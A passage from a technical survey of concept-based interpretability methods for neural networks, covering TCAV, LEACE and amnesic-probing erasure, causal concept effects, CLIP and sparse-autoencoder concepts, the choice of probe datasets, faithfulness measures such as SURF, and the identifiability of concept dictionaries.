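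A TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so it can be 1.0 even when the effect on every picture is negligible. The sizes of the sensitivities can also mislead. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, give the example of a model that computes $0.1c_0 + c_1$, so that concept $c_1$ matters ten times as much as $c_0$. Suppose a hidden layer stores $c_0$ at a hundredth of its original scale and the next layer multiplies it by 100. A step of fixed length in the hidden layer then changes $c_0$ a hundred times as much as it changes $c_1$, so the sensitivities are 10 for $c_0$ and 1 for $c_1$. Bai and colleagues correct this by measuring the change in output per unit of change in the concept, though they say such extreme scaling is probably rare in trained networks.

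Sensitivity also differs from removal, because it measures the effect of adding a little more of the concept, not how much the concept already contributes to the score. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the zebra score is $h_1 + 0.5h_2$, and the concept vector for stripes is $v = (1, 0)$. A picture with activations (3, 4) scores 5, and its sensitivity to stripes is 1. Removing stripes sets the first activation to 0 and lowers the score to 2. A picture with activations (0, 4) has the same sensitivity, but removing stripes leaves its score unchanged at 2.

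### Projection and what it leaves behind

The simplest way to remove the concept is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For $h = (3, 4)$, the product $h \cdot v$ is 3, so $h' = (0, 4)$ and the score falls from 5 to 2. By this measure, stripes contributed 3 of the 5 points. The later layers process $h'$ as usual.

But the projection may leave some of the concept in the activations. Suppose striped images average (3, 4) at this layer and unstriped ones average (0, 3). The probe that produced $v$ used only the first neuron, perhaps because that was enough to separate its examples. After the projection, the averages are (0, 4) and (0, 3), and a new linear probe can detect stripes from the remaining difference in the second neuron. The rest of the network can use that difference too, so the drop of 3 points may understate what stripes contribute.

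An older remedy, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly fits a new probe and projects out its direction until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This can take dozens of rounds, and each round may also remove information unrelated to the concept.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found an exact condition that makes the repetition unnecessary. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activations are the same for images with and without the concept. A linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so when the two averages match, its average output is the same for both groups. For the usual kinds of loss, a constant guess then does at least as well. The guarantee covers only loss, so a linear score may still rank an image with the concept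 above one without it more often than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

Erasing the concept therefore means closing the gap $\delta$ between the two averages. Many transformations do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. If a concept is simply present or absent, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

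$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all images and $\Sigma$ records how much the neurons vary, separately and together. Every image moves parallel to $\delta$, by an amount that depends on how strongly its activations suggest stripes. Neurons that vary a lot for other reasons count for less.

Suppose half the images in the example are striped, so $\mu = (1.5, 3.5)$, and within each group the neurons vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An image at (6, 3) has a high value on the first neuron, but that neuron varies so much that the value is weak evidence of stripes, so LEACE shifts the image by only (1.5, 0.5). An orthogonal projection that closes the same gap, measured from the same average, would shift it by (3.9, 1.3). Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move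 each point to the nearest place on a given line or plane. Belrose and colleagues point out that erasure determines only the direction to collapse, not the line or plane where the points land, and a different line or plane can be closer on average.

LEACE moves the average striped image from (3, 4) to (1.5, 3.5), which lowers its score from 5 to 3.25. The simple projection lowered the same image's score to 2, and the average unstriped image scores 1.5. Stripes therefore add 1.75, 3 or 3.5 points, depending on whether their absence means an average amount of stripes, a zero along $v$ or a typical unstriped image. Removing a concept from activations requires a reference, just as removing part of a picture does. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection dataset, because a value of zero there naturally means that a symptom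 is absent.

LEACE also removes only information that a linear classifier can use. In the earlier example with tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the four corners of a square, the striped and unstriped animals have the same average, (0, 0). LEACE would leave those activations unchanged, although the next layer could easily separate the groups. Belrose and colleagues suspect that there is no practical way to erase nonlinear information without damaging the rest, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

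Even linear information can remain within a single category, because two groups with equal averages overall may have different averages among, say, zebras. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each category. A result from Belrose and colleagues may illustrate the problem. They erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession from the erased representations. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

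### Encoded information and used information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use removal to distinguish the properties a layer encodes from those the network uses, which probing tends to conflate. A layer encodes a property if a probe can read it from the activations, but the network uses that property only if its predictions get worse without it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text, and erased grammatical properties from its last layer by iterative nullspace projection. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted 94% of words correctly, which is high because the input in this experiment included the word to be predicted.

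| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
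| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing them did no harm. Broad parts of speech were both encoded and used, since erasing them did far more damage than removing 264 random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing 738 random directions from the 768 dimensions of BERT's last layer was almost as destructive as erasing those relations. Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, though six properties are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

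"Unused" here means unused from that layer onwards. Before any erasure, BERT predicted masked words with 57.7% accuracy. Erasing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and erasing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and then carry the information forward without using it.

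The method of erasure also affects the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions. The older method, iterative projection, removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left some of the information. The largest effect was at layer 11 of 12 with LEACE but at layer 6 with iterative projection, so the older method alone would have suggested that BERT relies on parts of speech in the middle of the network.

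They then erased information about parts of speech at every layer of several larger language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting LEACE anew at each one because each edit changes what the next layer receives. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, which meets the same condition on the averages but makes larger changes, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so much of SAL's extra damage probably came from removing other information.

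### Changing the concept in the picture

Another approach changes the concept in the picture and lets the network compute all its activations afresh. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

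Here $I$ is an image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The notation $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present without changing anything else. This differs from comparing pictures that already contain the concept with pictures that don't. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together, but a classifier recognises bicycles without using the cars. Its average "bicycle" score will still be higher for pictures with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would leave the scores unchanged, so the cars' causal effect on the score is zero.

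Goyal and colleagues first tested a classifier that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in artificial pictures of a single bar. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green, which they could change exactly. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. They suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused TCAV's error. Because TCAV counts only the sign of each picture's sensitivity to the concept, a tiny sensitivity in the same direction for every picture would also give a score of 1.0.

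They also made more realistic pictures by pasting an object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, categories chosen because they are easy to confuse. When the categories were easier to tell apart, the classifiers did not use the object and the effect was zero.

Most real photographs are much harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained an image generator that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code, the category and the concept label. They estimated the concept's effect in two ways, each time comparing the classifier's output on a pair of pictures. For the first estimate, they generated both pictures from the same random code and changed only the concept label. For the second, they encoded a real picture and rebuilt it with the opposite label. The table compares both estimates with the true effect, the TCAV score, and the difference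 in the classifier's output between unedited pictures with and without the concept.

| Training data | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real pictures | Unedited pictures | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red in 99% of horizontal bars, 1% of vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red in 99% of horizontal bars, 50% of vertical | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
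| Object in 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms, 1% of showers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms, 50% of showers | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The generated pairs came within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. Editing real pictures was less reliable, and in one case it estimated an effect of 0.39 as 0.04. Comparing unedited pictures always exaggerated the effect. The TCAV column gives a share of pictures, with 0.5 as neutral, so 0.94 beside 0.33 is not an overestimate in the same sense. Still, TCAV barely distinguished effects that differed by a factor of two.

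There is no exact edit to check against for photographs of faces. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell women from men on sets that varied in how unevenly hair colour was distributed, and estimated the effect of blonde hair. For the most uneven set, the estimate was 0.585 with their own generated pairs and 0.523 with StarGAN, a separate face-editing program. The two programs could share errors, so this is weaker support than the table. They also recommend checking a generator with a concept that must have a large effect, such as the category itself, and one that can't have any, such as a random tag. On coloured digits, the first check gave 0.152, out of a possible maximum of about 0.2, and the second gave 0.003.

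The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts and difficult for a zebra's stripes and its coat. The effect is an average, so it can be zero when a concept raises the score in half the pictures and lowers it equally in the rest. Editing a picture changes the activations in every layer at once, so the effect doesn't show where in the network the concept matters.

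### Removing concepts from CLIP

CLIP can classify a picture by scoring how well each category name fits it and choosing the name with the highest score. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) splits each score into contributions from 4,751 phrases, such as "a shark fin" or "green, leafy base". The picture and the category name each get a value for every phrase. Multiplying the two values gives the phrase's contribution, and the contributions add up to the score. In a test on 5,000 pictures, dropping the ten largest contributions to each score changed 16.9% of the predictions, compared with 1.4% after dropping ten random ones. The paper concludes that the concepts directly mediate CLIP's predictions.

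The test is too weak to support that conclusion. It subtracts terms from a reconstruction of CLIP's score without changing CLIP's own activations. The reconstruction is good and matches CLIP's choice of category for 93% of pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. But the drop in the score is by definition the sum of the terms removed, so removing the largest terms has to lower it more than removing random ones. The phrases also overlap heavily. For one picture of a tiger shark, the top contributions included "a shark", "other sharks", "a shark cage" and "a shark fin", so removing a few of them leaves much of the same information in the sum.

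*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) translates a vision model's activations into the space of a model that handles both images and text, where each concept has a known vector. It erases a set of concepts there, translates the result back, and runs the vision model's final stage. If the prediction changes, that set counts as an explanation, and the method then looks for a smaller set that still changes the prediction. Erasing concepts in groups can reveal redundancy that erasing them one at a time would not.

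The paper compares its own method, orthogonal erasure, with LEACE and with a method based on describing the picture with a few concepts. Orthogonal erasure makes the result orthogonal to the erased concepts' vectors while keeping the original projections onto the other concepts. This protects related concepts, but it leaves unclear what removing "stripes" should mean if "zebra" has to stay at full strength. The two translations can also introduce errors, so a changed prediction needs to be compared with the prediction after the same translations with nothing erased.

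### Switching off sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides its own list of directions to remove. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features for blonde hair, for land or water in the background, and for writing in the picture. All of these could be shortcuts that a classifier should not rely on.

One could switch off a feature by setting its entry to zero and passing the rebuilt activations to the next layer. But the error in the rebuilt activations can have an effect of its own. In one early layer of CLIP, substituting the rebuilt activations raised the loss from 3.41 to 4.52 before anyone had removed anything. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids this by keeping the original activations and subtracting only the change in the selected features:

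$$h' = h - W(\alpha - \tilde\alpha)$$

As before, $\alpha$ records how strongly each feature is present, and the columns of $W$ are the features' directions. $\tilde\alpha$ is the edited version of $\alpha$. If $\tilde\alpha = \alpha$, nothing changes.

Baker compared five ways of choosing features in SDXL-Turbo, a program that generates images from text. The test covered 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles, so each removal had 50 target images and 950 others that should stay the same. One option automatically set the edit to the weakest strength at which a linear probe on the edited layer detected the object in at most 5% of the places where it had detected it before, up to a fixed maximum. With ESSI, Baker's own method, a separate classifier no longer recognised the object in 67.6% of the generated images. In some of the remaining images, the edit may have reached the maximum strength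 without meeting the 5% target. Baker also notes that later layers can restore the object, as can the text prompt, which still names it.

Choosing the strength by generating many trial images worked better. With strengths chosen this way, SAeUron, the strongest method on this test, removed the object from 93.7% of the target images, and the classifier still recognised the right object in 98.3% of the others. That is impressively selective, but all the strengths in the search were negative, so the edits pushed the features in the opposite direction instead of setting them to zero. The result therefore shows that the features can control whether the object appears, but not how much they contributed to the original image.

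A sparse autoencoder whose output directions stay at their random starting values is a useful control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained such autoencoders on a language model. They scored 0.56 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, so learning the directions helped, but many edits worked without it. The paper also compared the pictures that activated features from trained and random autoencoders in CLIP. Some trained features were clearer, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous.

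### Interpreting small and large effects

If removing stripes leaves the zebra score unchanged, the network may not use stripes, or it may have a backup, such as the mane or another copy of the stripe concept. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from each of BERT's layers in turn and trained probes on the layers after it. Erasing it from one of the first seven layers made the later probes only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had presumably recovered the property from information that a linear probe could not detect. Erasing it from a layer in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

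Image classifiers can have the same problem, as the full title of *Inference Dynamics: Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed* (2026) suggests. The paper separates three measurements: whether a probe can still detect the cue, how well the network performs its task, and how far its prediction is from the one it gives for a matching picture without the cue. An erasure can make the cue undetectable to the probe and still leave the prediction far from the one for the matching picture. The paper's method, Evidence Reset, edits the activations, using those the same classifier produces for the matching picture as the target. It therefore combines an edited picture with an edit to the activations, and it gives the cue's absence a definite meaning, provided that someone can supply the matching picture.

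A large effect is ambiguous too, because the edit may have accidentally removed a related concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested several tools that erase concepts from image generators. After the tools erased "cup", accuracy for "wine glass" fell from over 90% to under 50% in every edited model. A measurement of the effect of cups made this way would therefore include part of the effect of wine glasses. Elazar and colleagues check for such losses by giving the network the correct label for the erased property and retraining its final stage. For broad parts of speech, word accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing property was enough to account for the damage, though the retraining itself also helped. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had probably removed other information.

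An edit can also produce activations unlike any the network normally receives, and its output may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. In Baker's comparison, one version of a method called CASL made the target object unrecognisable to the classifier in 45.5% of images, but the classifier also failed to recognise 48.2% of the objects that the edit should have left alone. The second figure shows that the edit had mostly just damaged the images, whereas the first alone would have suggested partial success at removing the object. Baker points out that CASL was designed for a different generator and for faces.

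## How much does an explanation depend on the concepts chosen for it?

Every way of removing a concept starts from labels or example pictures that somebody chose. One can test how much this choice affects the explanation by changing the concepts while keeping the network the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

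One example uses 37 concepts to explain the prediction "bedroom". Each concept has a weight, and the weights of the concepts present in a picture add up to its score for "bedroom". The weights come from a probe dataset, a separate set of photographs whose objects people have labelled. A logistic regression is trained to predict the network's answer from these labels alone, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. The regression doesn't use the network's activations, so its weights show which objects tend to accompany the answer "bedroom", whether or not the network relies on them.

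### Two collections of labelled photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network twice, once with the 19,733 photographs in ADE20k and once with the 10,103 in Pascal. The table lists the concepts with the largest weights for four scenes.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
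| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Some difference is inevitable, because a collection can supply only the concepts that appear in it often enough. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. The two "bedroom" lists are compatible, since bedrooms can contain both lamps and bedclothes. But someone who saw only the Pascal list for cornfields might conclude that the network recognises them partly by dogs.

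Methods that do use the activations were just as sensitive. Network Dissection names a neuron after the labelled concept that best matches the regions where the neuron is active. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names when the concepts came from ADE20k rather than Pascal. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not responding to both concepts.

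They also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts, as TCAV does. The probes were accurate in both collections, but a concept's vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (0.078 in the text, 0.087 in the accompanying table), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The highest of the five values they list was 0.267, for "ceiling".

Such vectors can differ even if the network responds to the concept in the same way in both collections. Suppose a concept raises each of two neurons by 1. The neurons also vary for unrelated reasons, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 in the first collection and 3 and 1 in the second. A good linear probe gives less weight to the noisier neuron. If it divides each neuron's shift by its variance, the two vectors are (1, 1/9) and (1/9, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.22. Let the category's score be $h_1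 - h_2$. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the sensitivity to the concept is +0.88 in the first collection and −0.88 in the second. But adding the concept itself would raise both neurons by 1 and leave the score unchanged.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This should help, but researchers often have little choice because few large datasets have concept labels.

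Small changes to the example pictures can also change an explanation, so anyone relying on it needs to know where the pictures came from. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge subtly altered the concept examples without changing the network. This could make stripes appear unimportant for recognising zebras, and corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs. The size of the effect varied with the concept, category and layer, but the same altered pictures often affected explanations of other networks. Random noise also shifted the scores, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

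### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the category

A natural reading of "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" is that the network detects the fixtures and then infers the room. If so, toilets should be at least as easy for the network to recognise as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of an ImageNet network. They compared the performance of these classifiers with that of the scene network on its own categories, using average precision adjusted for how common each concept or category is.

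The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as body-part attributes and 65.9% for species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet". Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to recognise than the scene itself.

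They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the category. This rule may be too strict, because weak evidence can be combined into stronger evidence. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The comparison also favours the scenes, because the scene network adjusted all its weights to recognise them, while the concept classifiers had to use fixed features. Still, the results make it hard to believe that detecting a screen door is an important intermediate step in recognising a bathroom.

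People also have trouble with the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten pictures. Participants given concept explanations ticked the concepts they could see in each picture, and the interface added up the resulting scores for four possible categories. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each category instead of concept explanations.

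| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct prediction of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column is based on the category that scored highest on the concepts people ticked. The study used only pictures for which ticking every concept correctly would give the network's answer, so every error came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Guessing would give 25%. The concept explanations were barely more useful than the example pictures and took longer to use.

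When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a limit of 32, which the "bedroom" explanation slightly exceeds. The limit is based more on participants' preferences than on their performance, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody attempted the ticking task with more. Existing methods use far more concepts than this, with Network Dissection drawing on 1,197.

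### When the check does the explanation's work

Many newer methods need no labels because they search the activations for directions to use as concepts, then score each one's importance for each category. This avoids depending on a probe dataset, but someone still has to check that the directions account for the network's output. The check requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the output from the concepts. If the surrogate's output matches the network's, the explanation is faithful in that respect.

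*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that earlier surrogates were too powerful. The surrogate for a method called ConceptSHAP is a small neural network with about a million trainable weights. If such a surrogate reproduces the output, it may do so through computation that the explanation leaves out and that a person who sees only a few concepts and their importances can't repeat. The surrogate for another method, ICE, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original final layer. Both surrogates ignore the importance scores shown to the user, and both of the original tests cover only one category per picture.

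Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, simply adds up what the explanation displays:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\,c_{ik}(h)$$

Here $c_{ik}(h)$ is how strongly concept $k$ of category $i$ is present in the activations $h$, and $a_{ik}$ is its importance. SURF compares the resulting scores with the network's scores for all categories. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and computes

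$$\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two lists have nothing in common. If the network gives three categories 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the error is 0.2, although the top category is the same.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja used the final layer's weights as a perfect explanation, then randomized the importances, and then the concepts as well. A sensible measure should give a worse score at each step.

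| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's surrogate, same top category | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's surrogate, same top category | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, same top category | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate scored a random explanation far above a perfect one, and ICE's surrogate couldn't detect random importances. Matching the top category is also not enough. In the third row, the top category still matched for 97.5% of pictures with random importances, even though most of the probability was assigned to the wrong categories.

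The check favours SURF because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF's formula assumes. The complexity criticism also applies less to ICE than to ConceptSHAP. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show that if the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of concept directions and the final layer is linear, the two steps reduce to a single weighted sum. ICE's surrogate is then as simple as SURF's. Its real fault is that it calculates its own importances instead of testing the ones a method reports.

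Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on a ResNet-50 object classifier, using five concepts per category. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by a subspace instead of a single direction. ICE and CRAFT split the activations into non-negative parts, and CDISCO uses a standard matrix decomposition.

| Method | Probability error | Same top category |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
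| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but they set no threshold, and the sparse autoencoder is clearly much closer than the rest. On a network that estimates people's ages, it was off by 3.67 years on average, while CDISCO was off by 32.6. Part of the problem is that most of these methods find each category's concepts using only pictures of that category. Concepts found in zebra photographs may describe zebras well and still give a very inaccurate "zebra" score for a teapot. SURF counts this as an error, which is fair if the explanation is meant to cover the whole output, but harsh if it is meant only to explain why zebras score highly as zebras.

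As the number of concepts rose, four of the methods improved only slightly or got worse, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. SURF applies only to the last layer, because a weighted sum can't replace the nonlinear computation that follows earlier layers.

### Different concepts, same activations

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the concepts are the right ones. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a zebra photograph has activations (3, 1), and the zebra score is the first neuron's activation, $h_1$. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "stripes" and (0, 1) for "mane". It describes the photograph as 3 units of stripes and 1 of mane, and attributes all 3 points of the score to stripes. Another dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71), which we might call "stripes with a mane", and (0.71, −0.71), "stripes without a mane". It describes the photograph as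 2.83 units of the first and 1.41 of the second, which contribute 2 points and 1 point to the score. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, and both sets of attributions add up to 3.

Kůr and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the rest of the network can't magnify a small change in the activations by more than a factor $L$, the error in the output is at most $L$ times the error in the rebuilt activations. This limit applies whichever concepts are used to rebuild the activations, because the proof makes no assumption about what the concepts mean. Kůr and colleagues say that meaning needs a separate evaluation. In their tests on a ResNet-50, the actual error was between a tenth and a quarter of the limit.

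Sparsity can break the tie between the two dictionaries, but the result depends on the pictures. An animal with stripes and no mane, at (3, 0), needs one entry from the first dictionary or two from the second. An animal at (2, 2) needs two from the first or one from the second. If nearly every striped animal in the collection also has a mane, a sparse method may well represent "stripes with a mane" as a single concept.

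*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) calls concepts identifiable if a method is guaranteed to recover the factors that generated the images, apart from their order and scale. Its results assume that each factor corresponds to a direction in the activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, then succeeds if the factors are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and have directions at right angles to each other. Independent component analysis doesn't require right angles, but the factors must be statistically independent and at most one can be normally distributed. Real concepts often violate these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a network misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds.

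Leemann and colleagues also prove that correlated factors can be recovered if small changes in each one affect different pixels. A bird's wings and legs may meet this condition, but a zebra's stripes and coat colour do not, because they occupy the same pixels. A weaker version of the condition allows the changes to overlap but requires them to be at right angles to each other.

For sparse autoencoders, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different definition, which requires independent training runs on unlimited data to produce roughly the same dictionary and the same description of each input, apart from order and sign. Researchers can test agreement between runs without knowing the true concepts, and ordinary sparse autoencoders do poorly on this test. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder four times on activations from the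 vision model DINOv2, changing only the random starting point. After they matched the dictionary entries between runs as well as possible, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another. Requiring every dictionary entry to be a mixture of real activations made the dictionaries much more stable.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead compute the best sparse description of each input separately during training, whereas an ordinary autoencoder estimates it in one quick step. On artificial data with known concepts, their method recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On two vision and two language models, the directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average of six existing methods but only 1.9% above the best. For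 the largest dictionaries trained on CLIP, about 9,000 of 12,288 entries were consistent between runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder.

Agreement between runs is necessary for trusting a dictionary, but not sufficient. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, apart from sign, and Leemann and colleagues' conditions show how easily those directions can be wrong. Choi, Lim and colleagues found that agreement closely tracked recovery on their artificial data, though they say this doesn't establish recovery on real activations. They also saw entries split as the dictionary grew. One entry for golden retrievers corresponded to six in a larger dictionary, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles.

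### Judging concepts by what they predict

A defender of concept explanations can reply that it doesn't matter which set of concepts is the true one, as long as the concepts correctly predict the effects of changes. If two sets predict the effects of every edit equally well, choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

Whether a test can distinguish between two dictionaries depends on the kind of edit. In the two-neuron example, subtracting an entry from the activations lowers the score by exactly the predicted amount in both dictionaries, but editing the photograph can produce a result that only one of them predicted. If someone paints out the stripes and the activations move from (3, 1) to (0, 1), the score falls by 3, as the first dictionary predicted. The second has no entry for stripes alone, and its largest entry accounts for a fall of only 2.

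Existing methods have mostly done badly on tests of this kind. TCAV failed one in which Goyal and colleagues changed the colour of bars in artificial pictures. The largest test, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), uses text, which is easier to edit than photographs. People rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, such as the food or the service, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Each explanation method had to predict how an edit would change a language model's rating. Most did no better than a baseline that found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and used the model's rating of that review.

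The evidence from images is more limited. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits the activations of a ResNet18 that classified a photograph as "driveway" with 69% confidence. In two trials, removing a concept left the predicted category unchanged, and then adding another concept changed it, once to "apartment building" and once to "runway". The trials show that the added concepts affect the output, but not that the network needed the removed ones.

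*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a generator to edit the pictures themselves. In one case, the generator made a face old but without glasses or grey hair, and the classifier still labelled the person young. The classifier may depend on glasses and grey hair to recognise age, or the generator may not have made the face look old enough. *OCCAM* (2026) also removes concepts from pictures, and builds its explanation from the measured changes. Its scores are therefore results of interventions, but testing the defender's reply requires predictions made before the interventions.

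It is also hard to change one discovered concept alone, as in the erasure experiments. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) avoid this by first predicting a list of named concepts and then computing the answer from them, so a doctor can change "narrow joint space" and watch the predicted severity of arthritis change. An ordinary classifier has no such list. None of these studies tests whether two automatically discovered dictionaries that rebuild an image classifier's activations equally well also make the same predictions on edited photographs. This is the test most needed to support the defender's reply.

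## How can credit be assigned level by level, from objects to parts and across layers?

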